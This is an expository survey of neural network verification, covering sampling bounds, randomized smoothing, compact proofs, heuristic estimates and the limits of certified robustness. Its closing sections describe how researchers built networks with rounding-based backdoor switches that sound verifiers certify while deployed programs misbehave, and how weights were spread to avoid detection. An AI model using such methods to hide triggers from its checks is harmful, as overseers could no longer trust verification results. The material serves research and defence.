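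A basic version of branch and bound, which always cuts the longest side in half, did not finish within two hours on any of the nine. The 21 seconds above came from a different study of these networks. All box methods perform worse as the number of inputs grows. On a rocket landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided.

#### The whole output distribution

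Kofnov and colleagues bound the probability that an output stays below t, for every value of t at once. This generalizes the calculation that gave 97.44%. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions with flat sides, and if the input density is piecewise polynomial, the probability of each region has an exact formula. They bound other densities above and below by simpler functions, and bound a network with smooth activations above and below by two ReLU networks. With enough pieces, the bounds come as close to the true distribution as desired.

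They tested this on small networks with one to three random inputs. In one set of tests on the Iris flower measurements, the upper and lower bounds on the probability were 0.01 apart on average. Estimates from 100 million random samples fell outside these bounds at about 1,100 of 8,000 values of t. Where the distribution is nearly flat, the proven bounds are so close together that even a tiny sampling error puts an estimate outside them. However, the number of regions can grow as fast as the network's width raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. That is about 3 million for a network with two inputs and three layers of 12 neurons, and the calculation is infeasible for a digit image with 784 inputs.

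### Sampling with a stated confidence

The simplest way to estimate an error rate is to draw random inputs, run the network and count the errors. In the running example with c = 1.9, 10,000 draws produce about 256 errors, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.3 percentage points on either side of the observed rate. For a given error rate, the width of the interval depends only on the number of draws, so sampling works for images and networks too large for branch and bound. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound", because an unlucky sample can produce an interval that misses the true error rate. In their tests, proven bounds compared well even with ε-ProVe, a program that gives only a confidence interval.

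Sampling is an inefficient way to show that errors are rare. If n draws produce no error, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error with at least 95% probability. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion draws without an error.

#### Sampled ranges inside the network

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling to tighten CROWN. Its method, PT-LiRPA, keeps the backward pass but replaces the proven pre-activation bounds with the lowest and highest values each neuron takes on random inputs from S. The narrower ranges give tighter linear bounds on each neuron.

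Marzari and colleagues illustrate the effect on the small two-hidden-layer network used earlier to compare forward and backward bounds. The network's true minimum output is −33, and a backward pass using IBP's ranges gave a lower bound of −42. One neuron in the second layer never receives a value above 22, but IBP's upper limit for it is 28. Sampling 10,000 inputs gives a limit of about 21.9, and using the sampled ranges raises the lower bound on the output to −34.4.

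How reliable are the sampled ranges? By a result that Samuel Wilks published in 1942, the probability that more than a share q of all inputs gives a value below the lowest of n samples is (1 − q)ⁿ. With about 4,600 samples, one can be 99% confident that this share is at most 0.1%. (Marzari and colleagues apply the formula to the lowest and highest values together, which actually takes about 6,600 samples.)

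This still permits exceptions, which a worst-case certificate does not. To cover every input in S, Marzari and colleagues widen each range by a margin estimated from the gaps between the most extreme samples. They derive the margin from extreme value theory, which assumes that the distribution has a certain shape near its end point. If each end of a range is wrong with probability at most p, the ranges of m neurons are all correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For 1,000 neurons and 99% confidence, p can be at most 5 in a million, and the margin grows roughly in proportion to 1/p.

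With many inputs, a sample contains little information about the end point of the distribution. The sum of 3,072 independent inputs from the discussion of averages has a true maximum of 3,072ε, but the highest of 350,000 random sums is typically about 150ε. Such a sample reveals very little about the shape of the distribution 20 times further out. A formula gives the exact range of a purely linear neuron, but sampling has the same problem in later layers, where no such formula exists.

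The final bound may still be correct when some ranges are too narrow, because the method takes the minimum of the linear function over all of S. On one MNIST network, the bounds contained the exact ranges of all ten class scores and were tighter than α-CROWN's.

Marzari and colleagues also added sampled ranges to α,β-CROWN and tried 24 competition problems on a Tiny ImageNet network. The ordinary verifier proved 15, found counterexamples for three and left six open. The modified one declared 21 robust and left none open, in less than a third of the time. No proof or counterexample is available to check the six additional answers. (The paper's text speaks of giving up 0.01% of confidence, but its tables state a confidence of at least 99%, which allows for a 1% chance of error.)

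### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses an average over noise to certify a worst case, but for a different, smoothed classifier: the majority vote of the original classifier f over noisy copies of the input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter described the standard version, which uses Gaussian noise, in 2019. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and f predicts the top class with probability p > 1/2. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every input within the ℓ2 distance

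R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p.

The noisy copies of the input form a cloud, which moves by r when the input changes by a distance r. Of all regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement can lose the most of the cloud. This boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original centre, so if r is smaller than that, more than half of the moved cloud is still inside even this region. The argument assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size.

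In practice, p is estimated by sampling. If the network assigns the same class to all 10,000 noisy copies of an input, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified ℓ2 radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.80. If it assigns the same class to all of 100,000 copies, the radius increases only to 0.95. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.80 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius at most 0.80/√3,072, or about 0.014.

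For example, let f be a one-dimensional classifier that returns class A everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.11, where it returns B. With σ = 0.25, about 1.5% of noisy copies of the input 0 land in that interval. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A for every input within about 0.55 of zero, although f is wrong at 0.105. Averaging over the noise makes the vote shares change gradually, even where f changes abruptly. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the user has to deploy that classifier, which evaluates f many times for each prediction.

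Marzari and colleagues compared certified radii on ten images per network. The table shows four of their networks.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Smoothing | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

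The methods' radii carry different guarantees. CROWN's hold with certainty for every perturbation within the radius. PROVEN's apply to random noise, those from smoothing apply to the smoothed classifier, and PT-LiRPA's depend on the sampled ranges. PROVEN gains least on the deeper networks, possibly because its pre-activation bounds are still worst-case.

### Compact proofs of average accuracy

A proof about an average can also use an understanding of what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, all equally likely. The researchers looked for short proofs that the accuracy is high.

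They first worked out how the networks solve the task. A transformer computes attention weights, which determine how much each number in the input contributes to the output. In these networks, a number received about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so the largest number dominated. The network then copied the numbers it attended to. Its other parts, such as those that depend on a number's position, had little effect.

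Each proof consists of a general theorem and a calculation on the weights. The theorem proves that the calculation gives a lower bound on the true accuracy of any network of this architecture. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
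| Bound groups of such inputs together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Because of its architecture, the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers. The 95.3% proof therefore checks only the simpler inputs, which takes about 4 million times fewer operations. The 70.2% proof reduces the operations by another factor of 16, but the figure it proves is 25 percentage points lower.

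The loss arises because the proof must assume the worst possible value for every part of the network it leaves out. A proof that used only the attention pattern and the copying would apply equally to a network with the same attention and copying whose other parts combined to produce wrong answers, so its lower limit must be low enough to hold for both networks. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case substitution a "pessimal ablation".

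Bounds can also be loose because they combine worst cases that cannot occur together. To bound f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying all combinations of x, y and z, one can minimize f and g separately and add the results. If the minima require different values of y, no single input attains both, and the bound is too low. Interval bounds lose precision for the same reason. If g depends mostly on y, moving g's average over z into f removes most of the loss. This correction raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

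Small errors can also multiply. One simple pattern, hundreds of times stronger than the next, almost entirely describes the matrix that determines attention. But this matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gave no useful bound on accuracy. This happened in a one-layer network, and they suspect that such errors would also be a problem in practice for networks with many layers.

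### Estimates without a proof

The Alignment Research Center, which funded this work, considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* traces the difficulty to the error terms. A proof must allow for every way parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the network's behaviour. Removing these terms would require proving that no hidden pattern makes the errors line up, and proving that a pattern is absent is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, though treating the digits as random immediately gives this estimate.

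The centre, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation accounts for all the patterns found so far and assumes that everything else behaves as if random. Its conclusion is a best guess, which changes when someone finds another pattern. The centre produced one for the transformers that find the largest number. It roughly follows the 95.3% proof but estimates the leftover terms rather than assuming their worst values, and its results are much closer to the true accuracy.

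Without a proof, an explanation has to be judged in another way. The Alignment Research Center measures, in bits, how surprising the observed behaviour remains given the explanation, and adds the number of bits needed to state the explanation. Its example is a logic circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, which is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, and noting this lowers the total to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, which explains the behaviour completely and takes only 23 bits to state.

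### Cumulant propagation

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that estimates the mean output of a particular network from its weights, without running the network on any input. The paper considers fully connected networks with Gaussian inputs and independent random weights, as they are before training.

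The running example shows the simplest case. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. The ReLU of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s has mean s/√(2π). Here s = √2, so each ReLU has mean 1/√π ≈ 0.564, and the mean of g is exactly 2/√π ≈ 1.128.

In deeper layers the pre-activations are sums of ReLU outputs, so they are no longer exactly Gaussian. In a wide random network they are still close to Gaussian, because each one sums many small contributions. The method describes the difference with cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a distribution are its means, and the second-order cumulants are its variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

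The algorithm carries all cumulants up to a chosen order K through the network. It calculates exactly how each matrix multiplication changes them. For an activation such as the ReLU, it uses Hermite polynomials, a family suited to Gaussian variables, and drops the smaller terms. It treats variances and other cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once separately, because they are much larger than the rest. With this separate treatment, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ for networks of width n. When Wu and colleagues left it out, the error stopped shrinking as networks became wider.

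#### Gains over sampling

Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best algorithm needs about n times fewer operations than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activations, but the experiments used mainly ReLUs. At width 256, the method's mean squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same number of operations with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the method became worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but most of the current code's running time goes to minor steps that hardly affect this count.

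The method also estimates the probabilities of rare events, which sampling estimates poorly. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so the mean output is the probability that it does. Sampling could take 5,695 draws with the same amount of computation. If the true probability is 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695, only about one set of 5,695 draws in 100 contains the event, and the typical error of the estimate is ten times the true probability. At that probability, the new method's error was under 30% of the true value. It remained more accurate than all the alternatives tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

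The estimates are intended for use in training. If a dangerous event is very rare, ordinary training may never sample it, so the network never learns to avoid it. A calculated probability has a gradient even when no sample contains the event. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

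The method does not yet cover trained networks, because it assumes the weights lack the patterns that training introduces. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but leave this to future work. It is also unknown whether such methods can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow networks when the required error is very small. The input distribution needs an explicit formula, which exists for Gaussian noise but not for photographs.

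### How an estimate can fail

An estimate can be wrong without any sign of it in the calculation. The theorem of Wu and colleagues limits the average error over random choices of the weights, so a particular network may have a much larger error. The assumption that unexplained parts behave randomly can also fail completely. In the running example with uniform inputs, each of the two neurons is off half the time, and a third neuron that is on when x₁ ≥ 0.1 is on 45% of the time. Treating the three as independent gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.45, or about 11%, that the original two are off while the third is on. The true probability is zero, because x₁ cannot be positive when the original two are off.

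The Alignment Research Center accepts that its estimates are open to revision and hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for patterns. This search is hardest when somebody has chosen the weights to hide a pattern. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained or deliberately manipulated networks would require information about how the weights were produced, such as a record of the training. A verifier needs only the finished weights, and a sound verifier cannot falsely certify a network with a hidden trigger inside S.

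A correct estimate of an average, or a proven bound on one, can also mislead if the inputs do not follow the assumed distribution, for example because an attacker chooses them. Randomized smoothing does guarantee robustness against an attacker who changes an input within the certified radius, apart from a small chance that the random samples produced a wrong certificate.

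## Why a stable answer need not be a correct one

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same throughout a perturbation set. It may still be the wrong answer. Let F(x) be the class that the network predicts for an input x, and T(x) its true class. The word "robust" often covers three separate claims about a perturbation set S around x₀:

- Stability: F(x) = F(x₀) for every x in S.
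- Correctness at the centre: F(x₀) = T(x₀).
- A constant true class: T(x) = T(x₀) for every x in S.

The network is right throughout S if, for every x in S, its answer F(x) equals F(x₀), F(x₀) equals the true label T(x₀), and T(x₀) equals T(x). If any of these equalities is false, the network is wrong somewhere in S or its answer is not stable.

Without the true label, a verifier can prove only that a prediction is stable. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines a certified claim as one that the prediction for a specific input does not change under the permitted perturbations. The definition in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) also compares predictions only with each other.

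The margins in earlier sections used a label. In the running example with c = 3.5, CROWN proved that the class with the constant score beats its rival by at least 0.5 everywhere on the square. This means the network is right everywhere on the square if the constant-score class is the true one, and wrong everywhere on it if the rival is.

### Certified mistakes

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate measures how far an input is from the nearest change of class, and this distance can be large for an input that the network misclassifies or that an attacker has already changed.

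Suppose a classifier assigns negative numbers to class A and positive numbers to class B. An attacker adds 1 to the input −0.3, which belongs to A, and submits 0.7. The classifier answers B, and a verifier can certify this answer at any radius below 0.7. It could certify the original input only at radii below 0.3, so the manipulated input looks more robust than the genuine one.

Cullen and colleagues call this problem a paradox of "detection without distinction". They conclude that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk because users may expect more than the proof provides.

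*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) had already answered part of this objection by proposing a system that gives an answer only when it can certify the input it receives, and otherwise abstains. If an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the received input has a certificate at radius ε, then the original input lies inside the certified ball, so the network gives both inputs the same answer. In the example, an attacker limited to 0.5 could move −0.3 no further than 0.2. The certified radius at 0.2 is below 0.2, so a system that requires a radius of 0.5 would abstain.

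This defence depends on the limit, because the submitted number doesn't show how far an attacker has moved it. The attacker who moved the input by 1 obtained a certificate at 0.5 for the wrong answer. The theorem also guarantees only that the answer matches the one for the original input, and that answer may have been wrong. An attacker can still cause harm by submitting inputs that make the system abstain, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge.

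Certified accuracy is measured on labelled test data and counts only images that the network classifies correctly, so it does account for correctness at the centre of each ball. Mangal and colleagues prove that the expected value of certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius, provided that the true class is the same throughout each ball. Cullen and colleagues' objection therefore applies mainly to individual predictions in use, where no label is available.

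Test data can also show how often certified predictions are wrong. Suppose a verifier certifies the predictions for 620 of 1,000 test images, and 600 of those predictions are correct. The certified accuracy is 60%, but a certified prediction for a new image from the same source has about a 97% chance of being correct, because 600 is about 97% of 620. This estimate does not apply to images that an attacker has chosen.

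### When the true class changes inside the ball

If S contains images of another class, a network that gives the same answer throughout S is wrong on those images, even if it labels the centre correctly. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this failure on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their "invariance" examples change an image's true class while the network's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

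They constructed such images automatically by starting with a test digit and searching for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then changed the original toward that image within a fixed limit, making 100 images for each type of limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand, trying to turn each into another digit.

Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label.

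| Permitted change | Method | Images that people assigned to a new class |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, about 26 on average in successful cases | automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 in every pixel | automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 in every pixel | by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 in every pixel | automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 in every pixel | by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a 2019 network, probably trained with CROWN-IBP, that had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that radius, it gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63%. On the hand-made images, it agreed with them on 12%. A network that always repeated the original label would agree with them about as often, since they chose a different label for 37% of the automatically generated images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

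The proof correctly establishes that this network gives the original label at every point of the ball, but that label may not be the true one everywhere in it. At ε = 0.5 it cannot be, because changing every pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any MNIST image into the same uniform grey. For the same reason, no classifier can be robust at that radius on images of two different digits. At ε = 0.4 the original digit is still faintly visible, but a person with an image editor can usually draw a more convincing digit over it.

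An ordinary network, trained without any defence, did better on these images than every robust network in the comparison, though the sample is small. Among the automatic attacks at ε = 0.3 that changed people's answers, the ordinary network agreed with the new label on 33% and an adversarially trained network on none. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

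Changing the radius cannot fully solve the problem. If the nearest image of another class is at distance d from x₀, a certified radius larger than d means the network must be wrong on that image, while a smaller radius does not cover images farther away that still belong to the original class. Avoiding both problems would require a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it and one labelled example per class could classify any new image by finding the nearest example.

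The usual certified radii for CIFAR-10 photographs are 2/255 and 8/255, much smaller than the 0.4 used on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images. It is therefore more plausible that the true class stays constant within the certified radii on CIFAR-10 than within 0.4 on MNIST. They expect the conflict to appear on photographs too once networks become robust at larger radii.

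### Choosing the perturbation set

Small balls also exclude many changes that preserve the true class. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so its ℓ∞ distance from the original is close to 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. Dimming a photograph by 10% lowers a white pixel by 0.1, more than three times a radius of 8/255. Most methods still focus on ℓp balls, according to *NNV3* (2026), which describes a verification toolbox.

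The choice of norm also matters. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers perturbations that change no pixel value by more than 8/255. These include every perturbation of ℓ2 length up to 8/255, but only some longer ones. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, therefore train networks for several norms at once. They report that this also improves robustness to geometric changes and altered patches that the training did not include.

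Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness on ℓp balls is a minimum requirement and that these balls can be used to describe richer sets. For example, the rotations of an image can be described by an angle in an interval, which is a one-dimensional ball, even though the rotated images themselves do not form a ball. A verifier can add a layer before the network to compute the rotated image from the angle, then bound the combined network over the interval.

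Such a set can be easier to certify than a ball. Suppose a single parameter t between −1 and 1 sets both inputs of the running example, so x₁ = x₂ = t. The second neuron then always receives zero, and the upper line for the first neuron is t + 1. CROWN's upper bound on g is 2, the exact maximum. With c = 2.5, this bound certifies the prediction without splitting, which CROWN could not do on the full square.

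#### Rotations and camera motion

Rotation is harder because each pixel's value is a complicated function of the angle. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) encloses this function between two straight lines. Its program, Super-DeepG, samples a few angles and fits a line below the pixel's values at those angles, but the line may still lie above the pixel's value at angles in between.

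To correct it, the program divides the range of angles, of width w, into N equal pieces and measures the gap between the pixel's value and the line at the midpoint of each. No angle is more than w/(2N) from a midpoint. If the gap changes by at most L per degree, it can therefore be at most

L·w/(2N)

below the smallest gap at the midpoints. Shifting the line to allow for this makes the bound sound. The upper line works the same way, and auto_LiRPA then carries both through the network with CROWN or CROWN-IBP.

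Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend a similar method to camera motion. A formula gives the image of a flat object, such as a road sign, from a new viewpoint. They assume that nothing blocks the object and that the lens distortion is known. The table shows results from both groups.

| Source | Network | Permitted change | Certified images |
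|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | MNIST | rotation up to 30° either way | 98% |
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° either way | 65% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | rotation up to 5° either way | 18% |
| Durand and colleagues | MNIST | camera turning sideways by up to 5° | 25% |
| Durand and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | camera turning sideways by up to 5° | 7% |
| Durand and colleagues | Traffic signs | camera turning sideways by up to 5° | 0% |
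| Durand and colleagues | Runway classifier | camera moving by 10 cm | 16% |
| Durand and colleagues | Runway classifier | camera turning by 1° | 1% |

The MNIST network in the first row had a clean accuracy of 98%, so Cohen and colleagues certified every image that it classified correctly. This took 0.40 seconds per image on a GPU, compared with 211 seconds for the earlier DeepG on a CPU. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy was 74%.

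The low figures for camera motion do not prove that the networks are fragile. When Cohen and colleagues widened the intervals into which they split the MNIST rotations from 1° to 6°, their certified share fell from 98% to 86%. Durand and colleagues suggest similar splitting for large motions, which would probably raise some of their results. Their verifier also timed out on 178 of the traffic sign problems across all six types of motion. They had not trained the runway classifier for robustness.

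#### Blur, lighting and combinations

Some input changes have no convenient formula. For a wildfire detector, *veriFIRE* (2026) uses a small neural network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's blur function. This network turns four numbers for position, spread and intensity into a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, and the verifier checks it together with the detector. The certificate covers the imitated blur. *veriFIRE* describes the difference from the manufacturer's function as negligible compared with sensor noise, but this is based on measurement and is not part of the proof.

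Other work covers several changes at once. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) allows different geometric changes to several objects in the same image. For networks that locate key points on an object, *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) finds similar certified rates for small occlusions and for changes in brightness or contrast.

All these sets need a mathematical description. Snowfall, worn road signs or a new camera can change images in ways that a short list of parameters can't describe. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anybody can formally specify all images with the same meaning. A second network could judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. For natural changes like these, developers still have to collect new labelled images and measure accuracy on them.

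### Local and global robustness

The certificates so far are local, because each covers a set around one given input. No classifier that uses more than one class can be proved robust at every input.

Only a constant classifier can be robust at radius ε everywhere. If a classifier gives two inputs different predictions, we can draw a straight line between them and place points along it so that neighbours are at most ε apart. If the classifier were robust at radius ε everywhere, each point would have the same prediction as the next, and so would the two ends, which contradicts the choice of inputs. In the running example with c = 2.5, the two classes tie at (1.25, 0), and inputs arbitrarily close to that point receive different predictions.

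In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) make a global guarantee possible by letting the network abstain. Their definition requires that whenever two inputs are at most ε apart, the network gives both the same class or abstains on at least one. This leaves a gap between the regions of different classes where the network gives no answer.

To build such a network, they use a Lipschitz bound Kᵢ on how fast each class score can change anywhere in the input space. The network answers with class j only if

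fⱼ(x) > fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r for every other class i.

No perturbation of size r can then change the answer. The handwritten 3 scored 5.1 for "3" and 4.6 for "7". If both bounds are 1 and we ignore the other digits, the adjusted score for "7" is 5.0 at r = 0.2, so the network answers "3". At r = 0.3 the adjusted score is 5.2, which is above 5.1, so the network abstains.

Setting r = ε/2 gives the global guarantee. If two inputs at most ε apart both receive answers, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each. The original classifier must therefore give the midpoint the same answer as each input, so the two inputs' answers match.

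Leino and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 63% on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The Lipschitz bounds do not depend on the input, so the program can compute them once and then check each new input with almost no extra computation. The method therefore suits the abstaining system that Mangal and colleagues describe, since they consider linear relaxation too slow for it.

Another approach runs two copies of the same network on two inputs that are at most ε apart and bounds the difference between their outputs. Global certification is harder than local certification because the bounds must hold over the whole input domain. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best earlier algorithm could handle networks with at most several thousand neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, the specification format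 that the verification competition introduced in 2026 can express properties that involve several uses of one network, which the previous format could not.

A global guarantee means that a network's answers are stable even on untested inputs, but it does not make them correct. A network satisfies the definition even if it abstains on every input or gives every input the same wrong class.

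## Whether the deployed program obeys the certificate

The certificates so far concern functions on the real numbers. The deployed program computes a slightly different function, because it stores each value with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. Most verifiers round as well. A certificate can therefore fail because the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that is too high, or because the deployed network computes a smaller margin than the exact function has.

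### How rounding changes a margin

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and has to compute the margin

100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100 − 0.5,

whose exact value is 0.3. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Subtracting 100 leaves 0, so the computed margin is −0.5. If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101, and the margin is 0.5. The order of addition alone decides which class wins.

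Real computers keep more digits, about 7 in single precision and 16 in double precision, but the order of addition can still change the result. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when added from left to right and 0.6 from right to left. The order varies between machines because parallel hardware splits long sums in different ways. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check a network's outputs up to a tolerance, notes that merged operations and scheduling add further variation.

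In the running example, let c = 2.00000001. The true smallest margin is then 10⁻⁸, and a complete verifier with exact arithmetic would certify that it is positive. In single precision, the representable numbers just above 2 are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the program stores c as 2. At (1, 0) it computes a margin of exactly zero, which violates the specification.

If a neuron adds n products in any order, the rounding error is at most about n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 3,072 products whose absolute values add up to 100, this standard bound is about 0.018. Typical errors are much smaller because roundings up and down mostly cancel.

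If rounding never changes the margin by more than E, a correct lower bound L becomes L − E for the deployed network, and a lower bound on the mean margin falls by the same amount. Ordinary rounding therefore barely affects a guarantee about the average margin, but it can change the sign of a margin close to zero.

### Attacks that use rounding

Complete verifiers are especially exposed because they can certify inputs whose smallest margin is barely positive. Such inputs always exist if the network is continuous, predicts more than one class, and is robust at some input. Along a path from a robust input to a misclassified one, the smallest margin changes continuously from positive to negative, so it passes through every small positive value.

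Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this argument into an attack on MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses integer programming. They took 32 certified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find a point in the perturbation set with a margin close to the minimum. Starting from that point, they tried random pixel changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ and kept those that lowered the margin.

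Jia and Rinard repeated this for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a standard deep learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, the program misclassified an image even though the verifier had ruled that out. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. These figures do not measure how often ordinary certificates fail, because they chose the inputs to be as close to failure as possible.

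CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its relaxation gap happened to provide a safety margin. To make a CROWN certificate fail in deployment, Jia and Rinard had to design the network too. They gave one class a constant score of 10⁻⁷ and made the rival's score a ReLU that is never positive in exact arithmetic. CROWN certified the first class, but rounding in the deployed network pushed the rival's score above 10⁻⁷ with all five convolution methods. An attacker could multiply both scores by 10⁷ afterwards to make them look normal.

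An attacker can also design a network to make the error arbitrarily large. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a neuron around the sum ω + 1 − ω, with ω so large that double precision loses the 1 unless the program adds it last. The deployed network added it last and got 1, while the solvers inside MIPVerify got 0.

The researchers used this neuron as a switch in an MNIST classifier. Whenever the top-left pixel exceeded 0.05, the network changed its answer to the next digit. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of test images had adversarial examples, the same as for the original network. The correct figure was 100%, since an attacker can brighten that pixel in any image.

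Weights as large as 10¹⁷ are easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues also spread ω over 50 layers, with typical weights between 2 and 3. In tests of the switch alone, MIPVerify still missed it in more than 90% of cases. Their defence changes every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, so the two huge weights no longer cancel. The change left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. About half the time it disables the backdoor permanently, and in a test where the backdoor survived, the verifier found it for 98.3% of the images. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

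An attacker can also build rounding error into the deployed program. For a very large ω, a neuron that computes 1 − (ω + 1 − ω) outputs 0 in exact arithmetic but 1 on a machine that rounds ω + 1 to ω. If an output of 1 reverses the classes, a verifier that uses exact arithmetic will certify a network that fails on that machine. In 2025, researchers built networks whose classes flip only in a particular deployment environment, and showed that these networks mislead every sound verifier they knew of, even though the verifiers are correct about the exact function. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) note in *TORCHLEAN* that soundness for a real-valued model does not automatically carry over to the program that people run.

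### Wrong answers in the competition

Rounding also makes it hard to judge when a verifier is wrong. Earlier editions of the annual competition accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance. In the running example with c = 2.00001, the property is true on the square, but at (1.0001, 0), just outside it, g is 2.0002 and the margin is negative. If the tolerance allows this point, a proof and a counterexample can both count as correct for the same problem.

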